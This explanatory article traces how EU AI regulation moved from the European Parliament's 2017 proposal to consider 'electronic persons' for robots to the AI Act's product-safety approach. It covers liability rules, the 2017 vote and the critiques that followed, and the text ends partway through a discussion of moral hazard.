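# How EU AI regulation moved from electronic personhood to product safety

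## What must a reader know about EU law-making, liability and product safety?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 law that treats an AI system as a product its maker must check before selling it. In 2017, the European Parliament had asked for a different approach to be considered, a legal status that would make the most advanced robots themselves responsible for damage they cause. That proposal concerned who pays after an accident, while the AI Act mostly sets duties that companies must meet beforehand.

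### Who makes EU law

The European Commission is the EU's executive, the European Parliament is its directly elected chamber, and the Council consists of ministers from the national governments. With a few exceptions, only the Commission may propose a law, a power that the European Commission's *Law-making process* calls the right of initiative. Parliament and the Council can then amend the proposal, and it becomes law once both agree on the same text. If the Commission objects to an amendment, the Council can overrule the objection only unanimously. The Commission can also withdraw the proposal if it thinks the amendments change it too much.

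Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the two treaties that set out what the EU may do and how, lets Parliament ask the Commission to propose a law (European Union, 2016). The request needs the support of a majority of all members, not just of those voting. If the Commission declines, it only has to give its reasons. The 2017 robotics resolution was a request of this kind, so no majority, however large, could have forced the Commission to draft a law on electronic persons.

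Until 2019, by the European Parliament's own account, most of the requests for legislation it had adopted since 2011 had led to no appropriate proposal. Frustrated members voted 420 to 117 in 2022 for a report demanding a direct right to propose laws, according to the European Parliament's *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*. That right would require a treaty change. The Commission under Ursula von der Leyen, in office since December 2019, has been more forthcoming. According to Agence Europe's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament*, it promised to answer every request within three months, though it can still refuse. Rangel, who wrote the 2022 report, listed AI among the areas where the Commission had reacted in good time.

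The Commission also has to point to an article in the treaties that gives the EU power over the subject. For product rules this is nearly always Article 114 TFEU, which allows Parliament and the Council to bring national laws closer together where the purpose is "the establishment and functioning of the internal market" (European Union, 2020). If France and Germany set different flammability limits for stuffed animals, for example, a manufacturer would need two versions of the same bear, so the EU may set one limit for all member states. The article requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection for health, safety, the environment and consumers. In practice, protection is often the real motive for a law that is formally about trade.

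Article 114 does not cover tax, the free movement of persons or the rights of employees. Once the EU has adopted a law under it, a country that wants to keep or add rules of its own must notify the Commission and justify them on a short list of grounds. The Commission normally has six months to approve or reject them.

Another limit on Article 114 matters for electronic persons. In 2006 the Court of Justice rejected Parliament's argument that the law creating the European cooperative society, an EU-wide type of company, belonged under that article's predecessor (case C-436/03). The law left the national company forms as they were and added a new one beside them, so it had to be based on the treaty's residual clause, now Article 352, which requires every government in the Council to agree. The Court has never ruled on a status for robots, but an EU-wide one that sat beside the existing national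 categories would have faced the same problem.

EU laws come in two main forms. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to write it into national law. The Commission chose directives for its liability proposals.

### Preventing harm and paying for it

A safety rule might require a robot lawnmower's blade to stop whenever someone lifts the machine. The manufacturer has to meet that rule whether or not anyone gets hurt, and a public authority enforces it. Liability law applies after an injury. If the mower injures a child, the family can seek to make someone else pay for the treatment, but they have to bring the claim themselves, usually under national law, and a court decides it.

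Safety rules and liability are poor substitutes for each other. A fine for breaking a safety rule goes to the state, not to the person who was hurt, and a mower can pass every test and still injure someone. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they expect to pay for, but the incentive is weak if victims rarely win their claims or the company has no money.

How often victims win depends a lot on what they have to prove. Under fault-based liability, a victim must show that someone was careless or broke a duty, for example that a neighbour left a mower running while children played on the lawn, or that the manufacturer skipped a test. If everyone behaved reasonably, the victim gets nothing. Under strict liability, the victim must prove the damage and its cause, but not fault. German law holds the keeper of a car strictly liable. Since 1985, EU law has also held manufacturers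 liable without fault for defective products, but the victim must prove the defect, which can be difficult.

Supporters of strict liability argue that the manufacturer or owner can insure against accidents and spread the cost over many customers, while an injured child can't. Opponents argue that it makes careful companies pay for accidents they could not have prevented, which may keep useful products off the market. Autonomous machines intensify this disagreement because it can be very hard to show whose carelessness, if anyone's, caused a machine's decision.

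### Legal persons and limited companies

Either kind of claim needs a defendant with legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own assets, and sue or be sued. Humans and companies both have it, so people can sue a company without believing that it has a mind.

Say Anna starts a delivery business as a German limited company, a GmbH, and puts in the minimum capital of €25,000. The company owns the van, signs the contracts and owes the debts. If one of its parcel robots starts a fire in a shop, the shopkeeper sues the company. Anna has limited liability as a shareholder, which means she can lose the €25,000 she invested, but the shopkeeper normally can't claim her house.

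Now suppose the damage is €400,000 and the company has only its original capital and no insurance. The shopkeeper collects €25,000 at best, and less if there are other creditors, so the shopkeeper bears at least €375,000 of the loss.

Legal systems tolerate this because limited liability encourages people to invest in risky businesses. They try to limit the damage by holding directors personally liable for some kinds of misconduct, making companies publish accounts, and requiring insurance for dangerous activities such as driving. Minimum capital requirements give little protection. In Germany, for example, founders can start one version of the GmbH, the German limited liability company, with a single euro.

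Legal personality and limited liability are also separate. A French *société en nom collectif*, a type of partnership, is a legal person with its own property, but its partners are personally liable for all its debts. So making a robot a legal person would not by itself settle whether its owner or manufacturer still had to pay. That would depend on how the legislature defined the status. A robot with no assets and no insurance could not compensate a victim, just as Anna's company could not without the €25,000.

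### How a toy reaches the market

EU product-safety law works quite differently, using a basic method that dates from 1985. Before then, the European legislature tried to write detailed technical specifications for each product into the law itself, which was very slow. In the EU Council's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), governments agreed to refer to technical standards instead. Under this "New Approach", the law contains only the essential requirements, as CEN, one of the three European standards bodies, explains in *The 'New Approach'*. The engineering detail goes into the standards.

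In 2008 the EU turned this method into a common template, the New Legislative Framework (NLF), with shared definitions, assessment procedures and rules for the bodies that test products. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists 30 laws that follow it, including the AI Act and laws on lifts, fireworks, recreational boats and medical devices.

A toy bear with a battery and a speaker shows how the template works. The newest EU rules for toys are in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), whose legal basis is Article 114. The regulation has been in force since January 2026, but most of it applies only from August 2030 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Until then, toys fall under a 2009 directive that has much the same sequence of steps.

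The toy Regulation sets specific requirements on mechanical hazards, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity, plus a general safety requirement for any danger the legislature did not think of. The bear, for example, must not choke a child or damage a child's hearing, and its battery must be hard for children to reach. The manufacturer must consider both the intended and the foreseeable use, bearing in mind that children are less careful than adults. If the bear contains AI, it must also comply with the AI Act.

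Standards turn a requirement such as "must not choke a child" into something an engineer can measure. European toy standards, for example, include a small test cylinder, and a toy for under-threes fails if a loose part fits inside it. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has adopted at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but EU-OSHA's *European standards* points out that a manufacturer who goes another way must prove that the product meets the requirements. This gives most companies a strong reason to follow the standard.

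The weak point of relying on standards is how long they take to develop. The average is six years, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that it thinks would cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission also wants clearer rules on "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver. Industry groups dislike common specifications and want industry to keep leading standard-setting. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, reports for Parliament's research service that a June 2026 political deal on two other pieces of product legislation lets the Commission bypass the standards bodies only as a last resort.

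The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the bear meets the requirements. The first procedure in the European Union's annex for toys is internal production control. The manufacturer compiles the technical documentation, controls its own production and vouches for the result, and no outsider checks the bear before it goes on sale. In another procedure, EU-type examination, an independent testing organisation called a notified body examines the design. Broadly, a toy manufacturer may assess itself if harmonised standards cover all the relevant hazards and it has followed them. Otherwise, it needs EU-type examination.

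The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the bear. According to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*, toys must carry this mark, which indicates that they meet EU safety standards. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration, though many shoppers take it for an official seal of approval, and a self-assessed toy may not have been checked by anyone else. A manufacturer that meets the rules can sell the toy throughout the EU, because no member state may demand extra safety features for the same hazards.

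The first supply of each bear in the EU counts as "placing on the market", and most of the duties apply at that moment. The European Commission's official handbook, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), describes the obligations of manufacturers, importers, distributors and the warehouses that pack and ship for online sellers.

After that, national market surveillance authorities take samples from shops and websites, test them and follow up complaints. If the bear turns out to be dangerous, they can order the company to fix it, to withdraw it, which stops further sales, or to recall it, which means getting back the bears already sold. They warn the other countries through Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products.

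A system that lets manufacturers declare their own products compliant needs outside checks, and there are few. By Ashton's figures, authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and the Commission calls market surveillance "insufficient". Safety Gate carried 4,671 alerts in 2025, 16% of them for toys. In a campaign that spring, authorities examined toys and small electronics from four big online marketplaces. They found 55% non-compliant, and laboratory tests found 84% dangerous. The authorities targeted products they expected to be a problem, so these rates are a poor guide to the average toy in a shop, but they do show that many non-compliant products reach customers.

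The other weakness is the focus on the moment of first sale. Ashton writes that the Commission noted in a 2022 evaluation that this focus fits poorly with products that people repair or recycle, since their compliance may need to be reassessed later. Software raises the same difficulty much more often because, unlike a toy bear on a shelf, it changes with every update after the manufacturer has assessed it.

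### Timeline, 2016 to December 2026

The dates for the AI Act come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The dates for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

- May 2016: Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, presents a draft report on civil law rules for robots.
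- 16 February 2017: Parliament asks the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons".
- June 2018: the Commission appoints its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which works until 2020.
- April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- September 2022: the Commission proposes an AI Liability Directive and a revised Product Liability Directive.
- 2024: the AI Act appears in the Official Journal on 12 July, and the EU adopts the revised Product Liability Directive in October.
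- February 2025: the AI Act's first prohibitions apply, and the Commission announces that it will withdraw the AI Liability Directive.
- 2 August 2025: rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, start to apply.
- Summer 2026: the Digital Omnibus enters into force on 27 July and postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028; most other AI Act rules apply from 2 August.
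- December 2026: new prohibitions from the Omnibus apply from 2 December, and the revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December.

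## What did the European Parliament propose in 2017?

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots. Its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), mainly aimed to settle who pays when a robot causes damage, but it also covers drones, surgical robots, a possible EU robotics agency and a code of conduct for engineers. Electronic persons appear in one sub-paragraph of the 68-paragraph text, where Parliament asked the Commission only to consider creating that legal status.

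### From RoboLaw to the resolution

Parliament's work on robots grew out of RoboLaw, a research project the Commission funded to get suggestions for regulating robotic technologies. The project delivered its guidelines in 2014. Mady Delvaux, a former minister who entered Parliament that year, heard about the project at a workshop in the autumn. She told Weng (2016) in *A European perspective on robot law*, an interview for Robohub, that RoboLaw "laid the cornerstone of our work".

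In 2015, the legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics chaired by Delvaux. She presented her draft report on 31 May 2016. Paragraph 31 of the draft listed legal solutions for the Commission to consider. Under point (f), at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage they cause.

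In the final text of February 2017, the proposal became paragraph 59(f) and was worded more cautiously. The new status would come only "in the long run". The text no longer mentioned rights for electronic persons and described them only as "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The draft had also applied electronic personality to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties on their own, and the final text added "possibly" before this provision.

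Dropping the word "rights" did not remove the need for legal personality. A robot must have some to owe compensation, though nothing like the rights of a human being.

The words "in the long run" brought the text closer to what Delvaux was already saying in interviews. In July 2016, about six weeks after the draft, she told Weng that an "e-personality" for self-learning robots could be a way forward, but that more urgent problems, such as self-driving cars and drones, had to come first. She said personhood "could be an option later, in a second step".

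Members proposed 926 amendments, according to Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files. Some of those in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) concerned tone. Three liberal members wanted to delete the opening recital, which begins with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, but it stayed. Three centre-right members wanted the text to record a warning from robotics researchers that it "might be too early to create a liability framework". The final resolution does not include that warning.

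A study that Parliament had commissioned advised against electronic personhood, but the committee kept the option when it approved the report on 12 January 2017. Delvaux said then that Europe needed a legal framework to ensure that robots "are and will remain in the service of humans", according to the European Parliament's *Robots* (2017). Members also had a commercial motive, as EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) noted on the day of the vote. They wanted the EU to set standards first, so that it would not have to follow other countries' standards.

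### Why members thought existing law would fail

An EU resolution opens with recitals, lettered paragraphs that give the reasons for what follows. Recitals Z to AI contain the case for new liability rules, and possibly for a new legal category.

The European Parliament started by observing that some robots can learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions". It defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control, and called this autonomy "of a purely technological nature". So its argument did not depend on robots being conscious or having interests of their own.

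Parliament then argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the harder it becomes to treat it as a simple tool in the hands of its manufacturer, owner or user. Existing rules work when a victim can trace the robot's action to a human who could have foreseen and prevented it. If the robot learned the behaviour by itself, there may be no such human. Parliament concluded in Recital AF that the traditional rules "will not suffice", because they would not identify who has to pay.

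That conclusion holds for fault-based liability but is much weaker for strict liability. If a rule makes the owner pay for any harm the robot causes, the owner is responsible however the robot reached its decision. Parliament partly acknowledged this two recitals earlier, in AD, which noted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for a robot's acts. The real problem with autonomy is that it can make it harder for victims to prove carelessness or a defect, and lawmakers can address that without creating a new kind of legal person.

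Parliament then turned to the 1985 law on defective products, the Product Liability Directive. In Recital AH, it complained that the directive covers only "manufacturing defects", and only if the victim can prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The complaint about proof was fair, but the directive also covers design defects, since it defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Parliament's better point, in Recital AI, was that a robot that keeps learning after the sale may behave in ways nobody could have predicted when it left the factory.

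Recital AG extends the argument to contracts. Some machines can choose whom to deal with, negotiate the terms, conclude the deal and decide whether to carry it out. Parliament thought this made the traditional rules "inapplicable", which is too strong. A shop that sells through a vending machine or a website can't normally escape a sale on the grounds that no employee agreed to it. But contract law usually depends on what the parties intended, which is hard to determine when a purchasing program has picked a supplier its owner has never heard of and agreed to a price the owner never saw.

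A purchasing program, however, would probably not have counted as a smart robot. Parliament asked the Commission for a common definition based on these characteristics:

- autonomy, which the robot gains through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings;
- learning from experience and interaction, as an optional criterion;
- "at least a minor physical support";
- the ability to adapt its behaviour to its environment;
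- the absence of biological life.

On the natural reading of "minor physical support", the robot needs a body of its own, which excludes trading algorithms and chatbots, although a lawyer could have argued that all software qualifies because it runs on a physical computer. The contract problem in recital AG arises mostly with pure software, so the definition excluded the systems that the recital describes best. In 2017 the typical worry was a self-driving car or a care robot that hurts someone.

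### Six options for the Commission

Paragraph 59 asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" all possible legal solutions when it assessed the impact of its future proposal. The European Parliament gave six examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance, which producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to buy, much as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than pay for accidents without insurance cover;
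- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one fund for all smart robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee when the robot goes on the market and regular payments during its lifetime;
- (e) an EU register in which anyone dealing with a robot could use its number to look up its fund, the contributors and the limits of liability for property damage;
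- (f) electronic persons.

Together, the fund, the limited liability and the register already look a lot like a company. There is a pool of money for paying claims, contributors' losses are capped, and outsiders can check a public record before dealing with the robot. Electronic personhood would go further by making the robot itself the debtor.

Parliament was much firmer about insurance. In an annex to the resolution setting out what the Commission's proposal should contain, Parliament wrote that an obligatory insurance scheme "should be established", with a fund to cover accidents where no insurance exists. The annex doesn't mention electronic persons, so the Commission could have followed it in full without addressing legal status.

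Parliament also named Article 114, the internal market article, as the legal basis. That choice was plausible for insurance and liability rules but doubtful for a new EU-wide kind of legal person, given the Court's 2006 ruling on the European cooperative society. The resolution does not discuss this problem.

The European Parliament rejected robot responsibility most clearly in paragraph 56, just before the options, where it declared that, at least for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It suggested dividing that responsibility according to how much each person had shaped the robot's behaviour. For instance, someone who had trained a robot for longer should bear a larger share. A court would have to separate what the robot was taught from what it learned by itself, which sounds hard even with full access to the machine.

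Paragraph 56 is compatible with paragraph 59(f) because it concerns the present, while 59(f) concerns "the long run". Members voted separately on whether to keep the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56, and they kept them. Without those words, Parliament would have ruled out in paragraph 56 what it asked the Commission to explore in paragraph 59(f).

### Who would pay after an accident?

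Suppose Anna's delivery company, the GmbH with €25,000 in capital and no insurance, owns a parcel robot that keeps learning on its rounds. It finds that it saves time by cutting close to shop doorways. One morning it knocks over Ben, a pedestrian who is leaving a bakery, and his medical bills and lost wages come to €300,000. (All figures in this example are invented.)

Under the 1985 directive, Ben sues the manufacturer. He must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. A robot that hits people in doorways sounds defective, though Ben may need an expert to examine its software and logs. The manufacturer has two promising defences. It can argue that the robot developed the defect after it was sold or, in most member states, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time of sale. If Ben wins,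 the manufacturer owes him €300,000. If he loses, he can sue Anna's company under national law, where he would often have to prove carelessness and would get the €25,000 at best.

Compulsory insurance makes compensation much easier to get. Suppose the law requires €1 million of cover for every delivery robot. Ben claims his €300,000 from the insurer, which can then argue with the manufacturer about who should ultimately pay. If Anna has let the policy lapse, the compensation fund pays instead. At €200 per robot, the fees from 1,500 robots would cover Ben's accident. This assumes the policy pays whenever the robot causes harm. If it pays only when a human is legally liable, Ben must still prove fault or a defect. The resolution left open which kind of policy to require.

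With electronic personhood, Ben sues the robot. Suppose Anna and the manufacturer have together put €100,000 into its account. Someone represents the robot in court, Ben wins, and he collects the €100,000. Paragraph 59(f) does not specify whether Anna's company and the manufacturer are still liable for the other €200,000. If the new status shields them from liability, Ben bears two thirds of the loss himself. If it doesn't, he can still sue them, but with the same problems of proof as before.

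Parliament did try to protect people in Ben's position. Under paragraph 52, the future law should not restrict compensation for harm other than property damage merely because "a non-human agent" caused it. This would entitle Ben to the full €300,000, but he could collect only the €100,000 the robot has. The law could also require the robot to carry €1 million of insurance. The insurance would then pay Ben in full, and it would work just as well if the robot were legally a piece of equipment.

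The best argument for personhood in this example is that Ben would always know whom to sue, without having to work out whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the owner had made the mistake. Strict liability for the owner would give him the same certainty, as it already does for people injured by cars in Germany. The case for personhood looks somewhat stronger for contracts, where a supplier might want to know who is bound by a deal a machine negotiated.

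### The debate and the vote

Delvaux opened the plenary debate on 15 February by insisting that robots are not humans and that nobody was proposing to treat them as such. On liability, she described a choice between strict liability and a risk-management approach, and said the essential thing was that victims be compensated. She did not mention electronic persons in the speech, which the European Parliament's debate record, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), gives in the original French.

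Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal who spoke for the internal market committee, called the idea of electronic personhood "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, objected that both strict liability and an electronic personality would shift all responsibility onto manufacturers or robots. She thought people who use robots should carry some of it.

The next day members nearly removed the idea. A motion to delete paragraph 59(f) failed by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). If 15 members had switched sides, electronic persons would have been dropped from the resolution. Recital AF, which said that traditional liability rules would not suffice, passed by 547 to 45. Most members agreed that there was a problem, but they were almost evenly split on whether this solution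 was worth exploring.

The split did not follow party lines. In the partial breakdown on Parltrack, the centre-right European People's Party's German members voted 16 to 12 to delete the clause, while its Polish members voted 20 to 1 to keep it. In Delvaux's own group, the Socialists and Democrats, the Italians voted 17 to 4 to delete it and the Germans 21 to 2 to keep it. Even in the eurosceptic group that had co-sponsored the deletion, 13 Italian members voted to keep the clause.

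Sources differ on the vote on the resolution as a whole. Parliament's press release and news reports of the day, including Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, give 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The entry in Parliament's legislative database, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions, and other websites have copied those figures.

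According to the minutes, the final vote was 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. The other result is from a separate vote on the word "strictly" in the recital about holding manufacturers and owners strictly liable. It appears two lines above the final vote in the minutes, so someone probably copied the wrong line. The difference matters a little because a request under Article 225 needs a majority of all members. Parliament had 751 seats at the time, so the resolution needed 376 votes and passed that threshold by only 20.

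Delvaux was unhappy with the outcome because members had voted down a call for a debate on a basic income, by 328 to 286, and removed a recital from the committee's text. The recital, in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), warned of job losses and suggested examining a tax on robots' work. Her objections did not concern electronic persons. On Twitter she blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate", Agence Europe reported.

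The European Parliament's *Ρυθμίσεις αστικού δικαίου στον τομέα της ρομποτικής* (2017) contains short speeches by members explaining their votes afterwards, which show very different ideas of what electronic personality meant. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian from Delvaux's group, saw it as a way to compensate victims when no human could be held fully responsible. Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, objected that human rights belong to humans alone and that giving them to artificial intelligence went against the natural order of creation, although the adopted text gave robots no human rights.

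## Why was electronic personhood rejected?

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, advised Parliament's legal affairs committee against electronic persons in a study completed in October 2016, four months before the 2017 vote. She later organised the best-known protest against the idea. Some of the objections that she and others raised were about what robots could do at the time, but those that apply to any machine, however capable, have held up better.

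### The dilemma in the Nevejans study

Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, called a legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She was commenting on Delvaux's draft, which still gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". She agreed with Delvaux that it may be hard to establish what caused an accident when a robot learns by itself, and that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking. But she objected to making the robot itself liable.

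She started with the reasons the law recognises persons. Humans have legal personality because they are human, and campaigners want it for animals because some animals can suffer. The draft could not rely on a similar reason because it did not claim that robots were conscious. Companies have legal personality for convenience, but they can act only through humans, such as a director who signs a contract or a lawyer who appears in court.

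Nevejans objected to electronic personhood whether or not a human acted for the robot. If a human did, she argued, the electronic person would be a fiction like a company, and it would be absurd to build such a sophisticated mechanism for "such a pointless result". If no human did, the machine would have to act in law by itself, and she could not see how a thing without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own could do that. She suspected that Parliament wanted a robot with no human behind it, because a recital in the draft called for rules on how a machine could be held responsible.

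A legal person can still be useful even if a human has to act for it. Anna's delivery company acts only through Anna, yet it protects her house from the company's creditors. An electronic person could do the same for the owner of a single robot, but company law already allows this. Anna could put each parcel robot into its own company with as little as one euro of capital. Parliament never explained what an electronic person would add. Nevejans was therefore close to right, though for a reason she did not give, and that reason applies however clever the robot is.

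Nevejans's claim that a machine can't act in law by itself mixes a practical point with a philosophical one. In practice, someone has to open the court's letters, instruct a lawyer and decide whether to settle, and no robot could do that in 2016. She thought this would probably remain so for a long time and could not imagine it changing within the 10 to 15 years that the draft had in view, which end between 2026 and 2031. Her forecast would be wrong if a machine became capable of doing these tasks.

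The philosophical objection that robots have no consciousness or will would also rule out legal personhood for companies, which have neither. Nevejans could answer that a company gets them from its directors, but a court does not examine the directors' inner lives before making the company pay. It is also hard to see why consciousness should matter for holding a fund and paying claims out of it.

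Nevejans also warned that personhood could give robots rights that nobody wanted them to have. She asked whether a farm robot could demand leave, a care robot could insist on a salary before looking after an elderly patient, or a robot in a dangerous place could refuse to continue because it had a right not to be destroyed. If so, she asked, why would anyone buy one? This is one of her weaker arguments. A company can own a building but can't marry, vote or retire, and a legislature could likewise give a robot only the capacity to hold money and be sued. Parliament's final text dropped the word "rights" anyway.

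Her most useful objection was that, if the aim is to compensate victims, insurance for autonomous robots would be far more effective, perhaps combined with a compensation fund. In Ben's case, compulsory insurance covered the whole claim, whereas the robot's own account covered only a third of it. Insurance works equally well whether a robot follows a fixed route or can outthink its owner.

Compulsory insurance has problems too. According to a commentary published by EUbusiness, insurers who have to cover new risks without enough data will charge for the uncertainty, and high premiums could keep innovative products off the market. That may be right, but it doesn't support electronic personhood. A robot that must pay for accidents has to get the money from somewhere, and insuring the robot instead of its owner would not make the risk easier to price.

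Her last argument was ethical. She wrote that making a person out of a tool would blur the line between humans and machines, and would probably demote humans to the rank of machines. COMECE, the commission that represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, made a related objection. It argued that responsibility requires a capacity for freedom, and that "Freedom is more than autonomy". This is plausible as an account of moral blame, but lawyers long ago separated blame from the duty to pay compensation. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Legal personhood doesn't require a capacity for freedom either, since a newborn baby is a legal person and can inherit a house years before it can choose anything freely.

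### The open letter of April 2018

By early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics. Nevejans feared that the strategy could include legal personality for autonomous robots, as she explained in her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018). She wrote the Commission an open letter modelled on one by Elon Musk. The addressees of her letter included Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

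News reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept adding their names. Gizmodo counted 156 in April, including the robotics professor Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila, a former president of the main international society of robotics engineers. By 8 June there were 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a researcher who signed. The signatories wanted the EU to regulate robots with rules that put the protection of users and third parties first. They objected only to the new legal status.

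*Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported that experts called electronic personhood "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They argued that Parliament had justified it with the false claim that nobody could prove who was liable for damage caused by a self-learning robot. They attributed this claim to "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of advanced robots, a superficial understanding of how machines learn, and too much science fiction.

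Experts who were not signatories made similar points. At the Utrecht seminar, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning argued that people could still trace the human contribution to a robot's actions. Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics, told Gizmodo that she did not understand why people treated unpredictable behaviour as a new and unsolvable problem. She said that cats also make autonomous decisions, and nobody holds them legally responsible.

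The signatories were probably right about the robots of 2018. As an answer to Parliament, however, their argument misses. Paragraph 59(f) was about "the long run", and paragraph 56 left responsibility with humans for the present. If robots ever became as capable as Parliament imagined, this part of the letter would no longer count against making them persons. Darling's cat would, because the comparison works however little anyone understands the animal. (COMECE did not like that solution either and thought it problematic to apply the rules on animals to robots.)

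The Utrecht blog post raised a problem that better robots will not solve. Parliament wanted electronic personhood for robots that "make autonomous decisions", but it is unclear what counts as a decision. In the Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, a few fixed rules determine which squares of a grid are on or off, and one could say that the program is making decisions. A court would therefore need some test for telling persons from equipment.

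The register that Parliament proposed might have removed the need to measure a robot's autonomy. A robot would become an electronic person when someone registered it, just as a German limited company (GmbH) comes into being when it enters the commercial register. But if registration were voluntary and limited the owner's liability, the owners of the most dangerous robots would have the most reason to register them.

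### Person, company or trust?

The letter's signatories rejected three existing models for a robot's legal status. Under the natural person model, a robot would have human rights, including the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. The signatories thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

James Hughes, a sociologist who thinks future robots may deserve rights, told Gizmodo that this argument was circular. The argument seemed to be that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights only because those rights belong to humans. He added that rights conflict all the time, and that this has never been a reason to deny them to someone. A simpler objection is that Parliament had not proposed human rights for robots.

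A small point in the signatories' favour, which they did not make, is that the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". Companies can therefore invoke this right, and a robot with money and legal personality might be able to as well, even if the legislature did not intend this. A legislature that wanted to avoid this would have to consider it in advance.

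According to the letter, the company model fails because it "implies the existence of human persons behind the legal person", and a robot has no such people. But a legislature could provide them by requiring the owner or an appointed administrator to represent the robot. A German foundation, for example, has no shareholders or members, yet it is a legal person because a human board acts for it. This raises Nevejans's dilemma again, along with the question of what legal personality adds if a human has to run the robot's affairs.

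The third model is the trust, a common arrangement in English law in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the signatories' objections that trusts are extremely complex, would not settle who is liable, and would still require a human trustee to manage the robot's affairs. Complexity is a poor objection, since banks and families use trusts every day. The need for a human trustee looks more like an advantage, because Ben's lawyer would know whom to contact.

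Parliament had asked for a "specific legal status", which did not have to copy any of these models. The signatories showed that the existing models fit robots badly, but not that nobody could write a better one. They also left open who should pay Ben instead. One of them, the medical roboticist Dogramadzi, placed responsibility with a machine's owners and manufacturers, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), but Parliament's original problem had been how to divide responsibility between them.

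Delvaux replied on 13 April, complaining that the experts had read only part of her report. This surprised her because some of them seemed to have contributed to it. She said Parliament had never wanted to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk, according to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*.

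Delvaux was right that the text requested a study, which several critics had described as a plan. Other people Gizmodo interviewed also saw value in looking at the question early. Michael LaBossiere, a philosopher, thought no existing robot remotely qualified as a person but wanted to start laying the legal groundwork to avoid "blundering into a mess". Delvaux's reply defended the decision to request a study, but not electronic personhood itself. When she, its main sponsor, said she preferred a different solution, electronic personhood had very few advocates left in Brussels.

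### Would robots shield their makers?

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, had opposed the idea a year earlier, in an opinion adopted on 31 May 2017. Its members did not all agree beforehand, and Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) announced a debate with conflicting views, especially on legal personality. In a later summary of its position, the EESC (2019) argued that legal personality for robots would undermine the preventive effect of liability law and create a moral hazard and opportunities for abuse.

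Moral hazard means that people take less care when someone else bears the cost. Suppose each of a manufacturer's delivery robots has a 1% chance per year of causing an accident like Ben's, which costs €300,000. (These figures are invented.) A better sensor would halve the risk and cost €1,200 per robot per year. If the manufacturer has to pay for accidents in full, its expected accident cost per robot is €3,000 a year without the sensor and €1,500 with it. The sensor saves more than it costs, so the manufacturer fits it.

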